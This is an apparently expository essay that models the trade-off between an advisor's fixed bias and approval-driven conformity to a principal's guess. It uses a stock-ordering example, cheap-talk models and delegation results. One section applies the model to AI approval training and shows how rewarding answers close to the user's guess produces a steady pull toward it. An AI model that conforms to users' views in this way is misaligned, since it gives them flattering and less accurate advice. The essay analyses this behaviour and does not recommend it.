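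Statisticians make a similar trade-off when they pull noisy estimates toward an average. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply the technique to the effect of schools on test scores in a North Carolina district. For elementary schools, they estimate that it reduces the average squared error by 24%, although it makes the estimates worse for schools that really are exceptional. Statisticians calculate how far to pull, whereas the pull on the advisor depends on how much he wants her approval and how large his commission is, and nothing makes it stop at 0.138. The basis for the guess also matters. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) warns that pulling an estimate toward a target without reliable prior information is likely to make it less accurate.

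### How much of the bias has to go

At λ = 0.3, the average loss is 2.25 if approval has removed the bias and 4.21 if it has only diluted it. The original loss was 4, so the same amount of conformity reduces the loss in the first case and increases it in the second. An advisor who shifts his figure toward the principal's and then adds his usual 2 keeps all of his bias, and his average loss is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25.

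If a bias of c remains, the average loss is c² + λ²σ². At λ = 0.3, conformity adds 2.25 to the loss, so c² must be below 1.75 for the total to be less than the original 4. The remaining bias must therefore be below 1.32, a cut of 34%. Dilution cuts the bias by only 30%, which leaves the loss slightly above the original.

| λ | Loss if the bias is gone | Loss if the bias is diluted | Cut in bias needed to break even |
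|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.49 | 3% |
| 0.138 | 0.48 | 3.45 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 3.56 | 13% |
| 0.276 | 1.90 | 4.00 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 4.21 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 5.44 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 7.25 | impossible |
| 1 | 25.00 | 25.00 | impossible |

The more an advisor conforms, the more of his bias he has to lose for the change to be worthwhile. The required reduction is tiny at first and then rises very quickly. He has to lose almost none of his bias if he moves a tenth of the way toward the principal's guess, and all of it if he moves four tenths of the way.

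How much of the advisor's bias disappears probably depends on what the head reacts to. If she disapproves of the commission itself, he has a reason to give it up. If she only compares his figure with hers, his bias shrinks as a side effect of moving his figure closer to her own.

She would also struggle to tell from her own records whether the bias is gone or only diluted. At λ = 0.3, a diluting advisor's reports are 1.4 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so after ten seasons her estimate of his remaining bias could easily be off by nearly 1. A developer who can ask an AI model thousands of questions with known answers can estimate its remaining bias much more precisely.

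### Where a steady pull comes from

Both formulas assume that the report moves a fixed share of the way to the principal's guess. In an AI model, approval training can produce exactly this. Suppose the base model's answers to the stock question follow a bell curve around θ + b with variance s², and the reward for an answer y is −(y − m)², so that raters simply prefer answers close to the user's guess. In the idealized result that Shapira and colleagues start from, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr(y)). The product is another bell curve, and its center is (1 − λ)(θ + b) + λm, with

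λ = 2βs² / (1 + 2βs²)

Conformity only partly replaces the original bias. Training changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, so a bias in those answers survives in weaker form unless the raters recognize it and mark it down. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this kind of training as updating on evidence, with the base model as the prior belief. Here the user's guess serves as the evidence, whether or not the user knows anything about the question.

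With s = 1, the average loss before training is 5, of which 4 comes from the bias and 1 from the scatter of the answers. Light training at β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.17 and lowers the loss to 4.31, but training at β = 0.25 gives λ = 0.33 and raises it to 5.22. The threshold is λ = 0.31, a little higher than before, because training also makes the answers less scattered. The same training pulls the base model further if it is less sure of its answer, so with s = 2, even the light training gives λ = 0.44.

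### When the advisor conforms only sometimes

Advisors might not always move the same fraction of the way toward the principal's view. Some say what they think until the disagreement becomes embarrassing, and others give way on small points to keep their influence for large ones. One can infer little about the harm from the average amount of conformity without also knowing when advisors conform.

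Suppose approval has removed the bias, demand follows a bell curve, and one of these patterns takes the place of the steady pull:

- The advisor is exactly right in most seasons but repeats her guess in a random 16% of them. His average loss is 0.16 × 25 = 4, the same as the original bias.
- He repeats her guess whenever the truth is within 4.5 of it and is exactly right otherwise. He then conforms in 63% of seasons, and his average loss is about 3.8.
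- He is exactly right unless the truth is more than 5 away from her guess, in which case he stops at a difference of 5. He is honest in 68% of seasons, and his average loss is again about 3.8.

A count of how often an advisor agrees with the principal would therefore be misleading. The advisor who gives way in 63% of seasons looks far worse than the one who gives way in 16%, yet he costs slightly less. (This assumes that an error of a given size costs the same in every season.)

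### When the bias varies

The commission adds 2 to every report, but most real biases are less regular. If the bias varies for reasons unrelated to demand, the average of b² replaces b² in the formulas and nothing else changes. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses this average for an AI agent whose bias its designer does not know. It equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If the advisor's bias still averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 1.5, his original loss is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and the break-even weight under full replacement rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The weight rises because a larger original loss means conformity can do more harm before it is worse than the bias it replaced.

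The same formula applies to whatever bias remains after training. Bergemann and colleagues consider training methods that lower an AI agent's average bias but leave the designer less certain about what remains. Suppose training cuts the average bias from a steady 2 to 0.5, but the bias now has a standard deviation of 1.8. A developer who looked only at the average would see a three-quarters reduction, but the loss from bias is 0.25 + 3.24 = 3.49, hardly better than the original 4. A conformity weight of 0.2 adds another 1, bringing the total loss to 4.49 and making the advice worse than it was before training.

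The break-even weight depends on b, which the principal may not know. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticizes the classic models of delegation for assuming that she does, which it calls unrealistic for AI systems. If she has only a rough idea of the bias, she can use the average of b² over the values she considers possible. Her uncertainty about the bias then counts against the biased advisor just as real variation in it would.

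The verdict can change if the bias depends on the state, as it may well do. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal AI agents that recommend higher prices to users they infer to be wealthy, so their bias depends on the user. In the stock example, suppose the supplier pays more commission when demand is strong, and the advisor adds 2 plus a fifth of the amount by which demand exceeds 10. His average loss is 5. Pulling him toward 10 now also corrects his exaggeration, so under partial replacement conformity is an improvement up to λ = 0.5.

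Now suppose the supplier pays more when demand is weak, because he then has stock to get rid of. The advisor adds 2 plus a fifth of the amount by which demand falls short of 10. His average bias is still 2 and his average loss is still 5, but his reports already lean toward her guess before she rewards anything. Under partial replacement, the average loss is 5 + 20λ², so any approval pressure increases it. A head who knew only the average bias and the average loss could not distinguish between these two advisors.

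### When the loss is not squared

If the cost of a wrong order is proportional to the size of the error, the biased report and the midpoint report do about equally well, because both are off by about 2 on average. The break-even weight under full replacement therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

Partial replacement gains more from the change from squared to proportional loss. Its best weight rises from 0.138 to about 0.23, where the average miss is 1.64. It remains better than the original bias until λ reaches about 0.45. At λ = 0.3 the average miss is 1.68, so the diluted report is clearly better than the original advice, though it was slightly worse under squared loss. Conformity makes some of the advisor's overestimates larger and others smaller. As long as reports stay above the truth, these changes cancel out under proportional loss, but squared loss gives more weight to the larger overestimates.

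The thresholds can move either way when errors in one direction do more damage than errors in the other. According to *Forecast combinations*, Elliott and Timmermann found in 2004 that the best weights for combining forecasts depend strongly on how lopsided the loss is. Suppose the loss is squared, but a shortage does twice the damage of a surplus of the same size. The biased advisor's loss stays at 4, because his commission leads him always to order too much, which protects the firm from shortages. An unbiased conforming advisor orders too little about half the time, so his average loss rises to 1.5λ²σ² and the break-even weight falls to 0.33. If a surplus does twice the damage instead, the original bias produces a loss of 8 and the break-even weight is 0.46.

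## How much the principal already knows

The break-even weight of 0.4 applies when the head's guess has a standard error of 5. A better guess makes conformity less harmful, because the advisor is moving toward a more accurate number.

Her guess combines what she knows about a normal season with what she finds out about this one. Say the best order has averaged 22 over the years, with a standard deviation of S = 10. Each season she also talks to a few large customers and arrives at her own figure for demand, which is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of T. If both vary along bell curves, her best guess weights them by their precision, and the variance that remains is

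σ² = S²T² / (S² + T²)

When T² is 33.3, σ² is 25, as in the example so far. The figure she gets from customers has three-quarters of the weight in her guess, so if that figure is 6, her guess is 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 6 = 10. If she talks to more customers and T² falls to 4, σ² falls to 3.85.

| Error variance of her own figure (T²) | Residual variance (σ²) | Break-even λ if the bias is gone | Break-even λ if the bias is diluted |
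|---|---|---|---|
| she has no figure | 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 33.3 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3.85 | none | none |

In the last row, σ² is below b² = 4, so even an advisor who only repeats the principal's guess does better than the biased one, though no better than having no advisor.

Under full replacement, the conforming advisor's average loss is λ²G, where G is the average squared gap between the state and the head's guess. Since λ is at most 1, this loss is at most G, so it can exceed b² only if G does. A head without an advisor orders her own guess and loses G, while one who follows the biased advisor loses b². Conformity can therefore be worse than the bias only if following the biased advisor was better than having no advisor. Conformity adds at most G − b² to her loss, which is the amount the biased advisor saved her. This limit is 21 in the original example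 and 96 for a head with no figure of her own.

Dessein's condition for delegating to a biased expert has the same form. The conflict of interest must be small relative to the principal's uncertainty. His threshold differs because he compares delegation with listening to the expert and then deciding, rather than with having no advice. In both cases, though, a principal who knows little benefits most from a biased expert and has the most to lose by making him agreeable.

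### A guess that is wrong on average

The head's guess may also be too high or too low year after year, perhaps because the market has changed since she formed it. If it is too high by d on average, then G = σ² + d². Under full replacement only the size of d matters, so an average error of 3 in either direction raises G from 25 to 34 and lowers the break-even weight from 0.40 to 0.34. A head who knows the market closely can still make this error. With T² = 4 and d = 3, G is 12.85, and conformity does harm once λ exceeds 0.56.

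Under partial replacement the direction matters too, because the advisor mixes his own bias with her error:

average loss = [(1 − λ)b + λd]² + λ²σ²

Suppose b = 2 and d = 3. The advisor starts from a number that is 2 too high and moves toward the principal's, which is 3 too high on average. At λ = 0.1, his average error rises from 2 to 2.1, and the loss rises from 4 to 4.66. The slope of the loss at λ = 0 is 2b(d − b), so even slight conformity increases the loss when the principal's average error is in the same direction as the advisor's bias and larger than b.

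If her guess were 3 too low instead, the two errors would partly cancel. The loss would fall to 2.50 at λ = 0.1 and to 2 at the best weight, λ = 0.2, and conformity would still help up to λ = 0.4. A pessimistic head can therefore gain quite a lot from an over-optimistic advisor's wish to please her.

Her error and his bias may have the same source. Suppose she has used his old reports as her record of past demand, both to work out a normal season and to turn what her customers tell her into a figure for this one. Both parts of her guess, and therefore the guess itself, would be about 2 too high. Moving toward her guess would then leave his average error unchanged, and the loss would be 4 + 25λ², so any conformity would make the advice worse. She should eventually discover the error from leftover stock, but until then her agreement with him would seem to confirm his reports.

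### Following only part of the advice

The comparison so far assumes that the head orders whatever number she hears, but many people don't treat advice this way. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked people for an opinion, gave them someone else's, and then asked for a final judgment. They tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the advisor's.

Let the head put a weight of w on the report and 1 − w on her own guess, and suppose that her guess is right on average. The average losses are now:

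- biased advisor: w²b² + (1 − w)²σ²
- conforming advisor (full replacement): [wλ + (1 − w)]²σ²

With w = 0.7 and λ = 0.3, her loss is 4.21 with the biased advisor and 6.50 with the conforming one. The ranking was the opposite when she followed the reports completely, with losses of 4 and 2.25. She means to give her own guess a weight of 30%, but the conforming report already contains some of that guess, so its total weight in the order is 51%. The biased report contains none of her guess, so the guess keeps its 30% weight and reduces the effect of the advisor's bias.

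At a conformity weight of λ = 0.3, the conforming advisor is better than the biased one only if the principal gives the report at least about 90% of the weight. The break-even λ falls from 0.40 when she follows the advice completely (w = 1) to 0.16 at w = 0.7 and 0.05 at w = 0.4. For people who weight advice as Yaniv's respondents did, very mild conformity would cancel the benefit of removing the bias.

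In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015), Bednarik and Schultze note that simple averaging (w = 0.5) beat choosing the better of two estimates in most situations that earlier work examined, although that work left out the unequal weights people often use. Averaging helps because two people's errors partly cancel. With the biased advisor, it reduces the head's loss from 25 on her own to 7.25. The conforming advisor's error is always a fixed share of hers and in the same direction, so nothing cancels. At λ = 0.3, averaging with him gives a loss of 10.56, while adopting his figure would give 2.25.

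The reversal occurs because the head doesn't realize that the advisor has already taken her view into account. If she did, she would adopt his figure. The best mixture of the biased report and her own guess has a loss of 3.45, whether she or the advisor does the mixing. A head who gives each report the best weight between 0 and 1 therefore still prefers the conforming advisor up to λ = 0.37.

The rule that conformity can do no harm when G is below b² applies only to a head who orders exactly what she hears. A well-informed head who gives the advice only partial weight can still be harmed. With T² = 4, the best weight on the biased report is 49%. The mixture's loss is 1.96, about half the loss from either her guess or his report alone, so his advice is worth having as long as she doesn't follow it completely. If she keeps the 49% weight after approval has made him conform, her loss exceeds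 1.96 once λ exceeds 0.42.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions allow no compromise, such as whether to accept or reject a new supplier. Suppose the principal would be right with probability q on her own, and a conforming advisor is always right when she is right but endorses 60% of her errors. He is then wrong in 0.6(1 − q) of all cases. If a biased advisor is wrong in 10% of all cases, the two are equally accurate when q is about 0.83. The conforming advisor is wrong in 18% of cases when q is 0.7, but in only 3% when q is 0.95.

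Above q = 0.90, the principal makes fewer mistakes alone than the biased advisor does. So his biased advice is both worth following and improved by making him conform only in the narrow range from q = 0.83 to 0.90. The share of errors he endorses is not squared, because an advisor who endorses a wrong decision is completely wrong.

Bias alone may not explain an error rate as high as 10%, because in yes-or-no decisions it changes only the close calls. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) model an agent who has noisy information about a project and gains more than the principal does if a good one goes ahead. Suppose the signals are the simplest in their model, good and bad projects are equally likely, and a bad project loses the principal as much as a good one earns her. An unbiased agent would accept 25% of the bad projects and reject 25% of the good ones,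 because his information is poor. An agent who values good projects twice as much as she does accepts 44% of the bad ones and rejects 11% of the good ones. He is wrong 27.8% of the time overall, so this large conflict of interest adds less than three percentage points to the error rate. A conforming advisor's errors aren't limited to close calls, because he may endorse even an obvious mistake if the principal makes it.

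Garfagnini and colleagues also consider a principal with a signal of her own. She follows the agent's recommendation only when her signal is intermediate, and otherwise accepts or rejects regardless of what he recommends. The relevant q is therefore her accuracy in the cases where she listens. For example, a head might be right 95% of the time in the half of cases where she feels sure and 75% of the time in the rest. Her overall accuracy is then 85%, which is above the break-even point. But if she uses advice only when she is unsure, the conforming advisor is wrong in 15% of those cases, and the biased one in 10% if his errors are spread evenly.

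Garfagnini and colleagues find that in those intermediate cases the principal does better to hear the advisor's recommendation and keep the final say than to hand him the decision. Dessein, by contrast, found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The results probably differ partly because Dessein's principal has no private information.

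### A loyal advisor who knows the same things

An advisor's report can repeat what the principal already knows even if he isn't trying to please her. A politician's old allies may talk to the same people and read the same briefings as she does. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) ask when a leader should consult such an ally rather than an expert who has independent information but a larger bias.

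In their model the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader sees a clue that comes up yes with a probability equal to the state, so a yes suggests that the state is high. The expert sees a separate clue of the same kind. So does the ally, except that with probability ρ (rho) his clue only duplicates hers. The leader knows ρ and both advisors' biases, and her loss is the squared distance between her decision and the state. At ρ = 0.5, if everyone she consults tells the truth, her average losses are:

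| Whom she consults | Average loss |
|---|---|
| no one | 0.056 |
| the ally | 0.050 |
| the expert | 0.042 |
| both | 0.038 |

The ally provides 40% as much improvement as the expert, even though half of the ally's clues are new to the leader. At ρ = 1 the ally would provide none. The expert's bias determines whether he reports honestly. If he does, his bias has no effect on these losses, since the leader makes her own decision after hearing the report.

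Suppose the expert wants her decision to be 0.12 higher than she does, and his clue comes up no. If he is her only advisor, lying would raise her decision by 0.25. That would put it 0.13 above his target, while telling the truth leaves it 0.12 below, so he tells the truth. If she also consults the ally, she relies less on the expert, and his lie raises her decision by at most 0.24. The overshoot is now less than 0.12, so he lies.

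The principal then has to choose between them, and she drops the ally, though he is less biased. Once the expert's bias exceeds 1/8, he would lie even as her only advisor, so she dismisses him and brings the ally back if the ally's own bias is small enough. As the expert's bias increases, the ally can therefore lose his job and then regain it. This happens in a narrow range. With half the clues duplicated, the truth-telling condition gives biases between about 0.116 and 0.125. The principal's preference for an honest expert over the ally holds more generally, for any bias up to 1/8.

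Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in a revised version of the paper, find the same pattern when the ally's information is merely less accurate than the expert's. They compare Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defence secretary Robert Gates, with Boris Johnson, who gave a central role to his ally Dominic Cummings. In their view, Cummings's presence discouraged other advisors from being candid. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since other advisors may have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to how far a lie would move the prime minister.

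The ally resembles a conforming advisor with little bias, but the leader is better protected than the head of the firm. The leader knows how often the ally's information duplicates hers and discounts his report accordingly, so at worst he is useless. The head of the firm, who gave her advisor's report a weight of 70%, did not know how often it repeated her own guess, so she counted that guess twice.

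Park and Squintani also find that an expert who is too biased to be honest with the leader may still be honest with an ally whose views lie between the leader's and the expert's. The leader may then do best to let the ally consult the expert and make the decision, as long as the ally's own bias is not too large. Dessein likewise identifies cases in which a principal should delegate to an intermediary.

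### When her knowledge changes the advice

The basic comparison fixes the bias at 2, however well the head knows the market. If the advisor chooses his reports strategically, he may tell her less when she knows more.

Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example in which the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants a decision ⅓ higher than the one that is best for the decision maker. If she has no information of her own, the expert reveals whether the state is 0 or one of the higher values. When it is 0, he wants her to choose ⅓, but he reports honestly because she would choose 0 after an honest report and ¾ after a lie, and ¾ is further from his target. Her average loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

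Now suppose the principal sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the state is 0 and the expert lies, her signal usually points to 0, and she then chooses only ½, which is much closer to what he wants. His average squared miss is 0.05 if he lies and 0.11 if he tells the truth, so he lies. His messages become uninformative, and she has only her own signal to use. Having the signal therefore raises her loss to 6/85, or about 0.071.

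Extra knowledge doesn't always do the principal more harm than good. But Moreno de Barreda shows that, for an advisor with any given bias, communication ends if the principal's own signal is precise enough. The signal also makes the advisor less certain how she will respond, which leads a risk-averse advisor to prefer more precise messages, but this effect is weaker.

With an advisor of this kind, the formulas overstate how much biased advice is worth to a well-informed head, so they also overstate how much she could lose by making him conform. She might do better to promise not to talk to her customers at all, but the promise would be hard to believe because she always gains by talking to them once he has reported.

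## How much the state of the world varies

Some of the variation in demand will surprise the head however well she knows her market, and only that part makes conformity harmful. Suppose the firm orders coats twice a year. The best order averages 40 for winter and 10 for summer, with a standard deviation of 5 in each season. Over the whole year its variance is 250, of which 225 comes from the difference between seasons and 25 from changes she can't foresee. At λ = 0.3, the conforming advisor's average loss is still 2.25, as it was when all seasons were alike, because the head's guess is already 40 in winter and 10 in summer. An advisor who moves toward that guess keeps the seasonal pattern in his report.

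This is true only if he conforms to her guess for the coming season. If all he knows is that she once mentioned 25 as a typical order, he will shift his reports toward 25, making them too low in winter and too high in summer. The average squared gap between demand and 25 is 250, and his average loss is 22.5.

Doubling the standard deviation of the variation the head can't foresee quadruples the loss from the same conformity but leaves the loss from the commission at 4, so the break-even weight under full replacement halves. If the firm moves from school uniforms into fashion, a bonus that used to improve the advice can start to make it worse, even though the head and her advisor behave as before.

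### A guess that goes out of date

A guess can also get worse without the market becoming more volatile. Under full replacement with λ = 0.3, conformity becomes worse than the original bias once G exceeds b²/λ² = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4.

Suppose G is 25 when the head forms her guess of 10. After that, the normal level of demand moves up or down each season by a random amount with a variance of 2, and she sticks to 10. These moves partly cancel, but the expected squared distance from the starting point still grows by 2 a season, so G is 43 after nine seasons and 45 after ten. The conforming advisor therefore becomes worse than the biased one in the tenth season. By then he has given her several seasons of better advice, so his total cost since she formed the guess overtakes the biased advisor's only in the twentieth.

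A steady trend makes a guess out of date much faster. If normal demand grows by 1 every season, her guess is 5 too low after five seasons and 10 too low after ten, and G depends on the squares of these errors.

| Seasons since she formed the guess | G with random steps | Loss at λ = 0.3 | G with a trend of 1 a season | Loss at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.25 | 25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 35 | 3.15 | 50 | 4.50 |
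| 10 | 45 | 4.05 | 125 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 65 | 5.85 | 425 | 38.25 |

With the trend, the conforming advisor is already worse in the fifth season, although the trend grows by 1 a season, less than the typical random step of about 1.4.

If approval only dilutes the bias, a weight of 0.3 is too high from the start. A weight of 0.2 helps at first, but the random steps make it harmful once G passes 36, in the sixth season.

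A head who revises her guess can avoid most of this. Suppose demand takes the same random steps, but she learns its true level at the end of each season. In the long run, she does best by moving her guess about a quarter of the way toward each new figure. If she moved it further, she would overreact to single unusual seasons, and if she moved it less, she would fall too far behind the market. G then settles at about 33 and never reaches 44.4, so an advisor with λ = 0.3 remains better than the biased one indefinitely.

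She might not learn the true level, for instance because the shop sold out. If she has only the conforming advisor's reports and believes them, she revises her guess too slowly, because he has already moved each report toward it. At λ = 0.3 this does little damage, and G settles at about 34. At λ = 1 his reports only repeat her guess, so she never revises it and G keeps rising.

### When the biased advisor is strategic

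The biased advisor has so far added 2 to every figure, and the head has ordered what he reported. But if she knows about the commission, she will want to subtract 2. He can respond by adding 4, she can then subtract 4, and so on. If demand can't exceed 20, he soon can't exaggerate any further, because any number above 20 is obviously false.

In Sobel and Crawford's equilibrium, the advisor reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the standard version, in which the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for 20 thousand units, demand lies between 0 and 20, the head's best guess is 10, and the commission of 2 becomes b = 0.1.

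The advisor can then usefully say only that demand is below 6 or that it is above 6. The head orders the middle of whichever interval he names, 3 or 13. If demand is 5, he would like her to order 7, which is closer to 3 than to 13, so he says demand is below 6. If demand is 7, he would like 9, which is closer to 13, so he says it is above 6. At exactly 6 he would like 8, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which she orders. He never gains by lying, and she can't do better than the midpoints, so neither has a reason to change.

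The boundary has to be at 6 because of the bias. An advisor at the boundary must be indifferent between the two orders, so the point he wants, 2 above the boundary, must be halfway between them. The orders are the midpoints of their intervals, so the upper interval must be longer than the lower one by four times the bias, or 8. The two lengths must add up to 20, so they are 6 and 14. There is no room for a third interval, which would have to be 8 longer again. Even if the lowest interval had zero length, the other two would need 8 + 16 = 24.

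On the scale from 0 to 1, each interval is longer than the one below by 4b. N intervals fit as long as 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, and the principal's average loss is

average loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were all the same length. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths, because the long intervals at the top give her so little information. With b = 0.1 and N = 2, the loss is 0.021 + 0.010 = 0.031, which Blume and colleagues also give. In the stock example, the loss is 12.3, about three times the loss of 4 from ordering what the original biased advisor reported.

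A conforming advisor's average loss on the same scale is λ²/12, which exceeds the biased advisor's 0.031 only when λ is above 0.61. If the head could take the biased advisor's reports at face value, the break-even λ would be 0.35. Strategic reporting makes biased advice worse, so she can tolerate much more conformity before the biased advisor becomes the better choice.

This comparison is a little unfair to the conforming advisor because it assumes the head perfectly understands the biased advisor's incentives but takes the conforming advisor's number literally.

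If the range of demand doubles to 40 and the commission stays at 2, b is 0.05 on the new scale. Three intervals fit, with lengths of about 5.3, 13.3 and 21.3. The average loss on the unit scale falls to 0.016 and the break-even weight to 0.44. The table shows how the results, measured in stock, change as the range widens. Its last column gives the break-even weight against an advisor who always adds 2 and whose reports she follows.

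| Range of demand | Intervals | Loss with no advice | Loss with the strategic advisor | Break-even λ | Break-even λ at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | none | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2 | 33.3 | 12.3 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 3 | 133.3 | 25.5 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 4 | 533.3 | 53.3 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

When the range of the state doubles, the loss without advice quadruples, and so does the loss from any given amount of conformity. The loss with the strategic advisor only about doubles, because a bias of 2 matters less when the range is wider. His advice removes 63% of the principal's uncertainty when the range is 20 and 90% when it is 80.

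As the range widens, the break-even weight falls more slowly with the strategic advisor than with an advisor whose reports the principal could take at face value. Doubling the range halves the weight in the last column, but halving it with the strategic advisor takes roughly a fourfold increase.

### When nothing gets through

Two intervals fit only if b is below 0.25 on the unit scale. At 0.25 or above, the advisor always wants to claim that demand is high, so the head learns nothing from him and orders her own guess. Her average loss is then 1/12. With a conforming advisor it is λ²/12, which is smaller for any λ below 1, so partial conformity does less harm than the bias. With a commission of 2, b is at least 0.25 whenever demand varies over a range of 8 or less. A head whose demand varies this little might as well reward agreement, although she has little to gain from any advice.

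The limit depends partly on messages always arriving as the advisor sent them. Blume and colleagues show that a small chance of garbling can improve communication. In their example with b = 0.1, one message in 126 is random noise. When the head hears that demand is very low, she has to allow for a possible error, so she orders more than the message alone would justify. That suits an advisor who wants large orders, and he becomes willing to distinguish three intervals. The average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200, even counting the garbled messages. This would lower the break-even weight only from 0.61 to 0.60, but enough noise also lets some information through for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where messages without noise would be useless.

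Whether demand has an upper limit matters more. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik and others in which lying carries a penalty for the advisor, or some listeners believe what they hear. In either case, if the state has no upper limit, the advisor can reveal everything, since he can exaggerate every figure and a listener who understands this can work back to the truth. The head would lose nothing by listening to such an advisor, and even slight conformity would be worse if the head took it at face value. The bell curve in the earlier sections has no upper limit, so whether the interval result applies to a real firm depends partly on whether the advisor ever reaches a figure nobody would believe.

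The head and the advisor may also fail to coordinate on the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that before the advisor sees the state, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. But a game like this also always has an equilibrium in which the advisor says nothing useful and the head ignores him. If demand has a range of 40 and the two settle on two intervals instead of three, the head's average loss rises from 25.5 to 37.3, and the break-even weight rises from 0.44 to 0.53.

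### Letting the advisor decide

When demand has a range of 20, the head loses 12.3 even if she interprets the advisor's messages as well as possible, but only 4 if she lets him place the order. This is Dessein's result that delegation beats communication when the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty. An advisor who places the order has no reason to hide anything, so the order reflects all of his information as well as his bias.

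In the uniform example, delegation gives the principal a loss of b². If the advisor's messages distinguish two or more intervals, the second term of the communication loss, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², so delegation is always better. If the messages convey nothing, the principal loses 1/12 by deciding for herself, and delegation is better until b reaches 0.29. She should therefore let the advisor decide when his bias is below 0.29 and ignore him when it is above. She should never ask a biased advisor for messages and then decide herself.

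Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that the distortion in communication is an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in the agent's decisions. When the range of demand is 80, the head loses 53.3 by listening and 4 by delegating. Her errors also vary from season to season when she places the order herself. With a range of 20 and two intervals, her order can be off by as much as 7, whereas a delegated order is always 2 too high. A firm that can't withstand large errors might therefore have another reason to delegate. Dessein lists the principal's risk aversion among the factors that affect the benefits of delegation in the working-paper version of his study.

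When the head can delegate, she should hold a conforming advisor to a higher standard. Suppose the range of demand is 20 and her bonus would produce an unbiased advisor with λ = 0.5. The average loss with him would be 8.3, which is less than the 12.3 she loses by relying on what the biased advisor tells her now, but twice what she would lose by leaving the commission in place and letting the biased advisor order. For any λ between 0.35 and 0.61, a conforming advisor is better than communication with the biased advisor but worse than delegation to him.

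This works only if she gives up control. If she just promises to follow his figures, she will be tempted to subtract 2 once she has heard an honest one, and he will expect that. This is a problem for the baseline in the earlier sections, in which she orders exactly what he reports. That baseline fits a head who has handed over the decision, or who trusts her advisor more than she should, better than one who knows about the commission and is free to change the order.

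The head can also delegate with a limit. If she forbids orders above 18, the advisor still adds 2 whenever demand is below 16. When demand is higher, he has to order 18, which is within 2 of the right figure and often closer. Her average loss falls from 4 to 3.5, and the break-even weight falls from 0.35 to 0.32. A lower limit would restrain him more often but would also prevent him from ordering enough when demand is highest.

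### When the principal doesn't know how biased the advisor is

The case for delegation is weaker if the size of the bias is uncertain. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) adds this uncertainty to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds, contrary to Dessein, that the principal may do better to ask for advice but still make the decision.

For example, suppose again that demand lies between 0 and 20. There is a 90% chance that the advisor has no commission and a 10% chance that he has one large enough to make him want to over-order by 16. His average bias is only 1.6. If his bias were a steady 1.6 and she knew it, she would lose 2.6 by delegating. Here her expected loss from delegating is 0.1 × 16² = 25.6, not much better than the 33.3 she would lose with no advice.

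Communication works far better because she can be suspicious of high figures. In one equilibrium, the honest advisor reports the exact demand when it is below about 15.2 and otherwise says only that it is high. The advisor with the commission always says it is high. She believes low figures completely because only the honest advisor gives them. When she hears that demand is high, she orders 15.2, the average demand across all the cases in which she would hear this. Her average loss is 7.7. Blume and colleagues report a similar pattern in a model by Morgan and Stocken, where an advisor who shares the principal's preferences can reveal sufficiently low states exactly.

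She could get the same result by delegating with a limit of 15.2 on the order. The honest advisor would then order the right amount up to the limit, and the other would always order 15.2. Delegation without a limit fails in this example because it exposes her to the rare advisor with the enormous commission.

The break-even weight against this mixture of advisors is 0.48 if the head listens and 0.88 if she delegates without a limit. A head who has already delegated therefore has a much stronger case for rewarding agreement, but she could gain more by taking the decision back.

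Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof list other situations in which Dessein's result may fail. The advisor may observe only part of what matters, or the principal may have information of her own, as in the work of Garfagnini and colleagues. That information can also reduce how much a biased advisor tells her, as Moreno de Barreda showed, so it isn't only a reason to keep control. People may also dislike lying, which would make their messages more informative than the theory predicts.

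### What managers and workers do in the laboratory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested the choice between communication and delegation in an experiment where people played a manager and a worker. The manager was responsible for choosing one of three projects, A, B or C, but only the worker saw which of four states had occurred. In three of the states, they both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120. The manager could either make the decision after receiving a message from the worker, or delegate it and choose which projects the worker was allowed to pick.

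The researchers varied the chance that the two sides' interests would agree. Under the theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if this chance is above 70%, rule out C if it is between about 52% and 70%, and allow only A below that. Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when interests were less aligned. But the choice between delegating and listening showed no significant steady relationship with alignment, and managers often kept the decision. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim, described in the paper, many managers also declined to delegate when the theory predicted they would.

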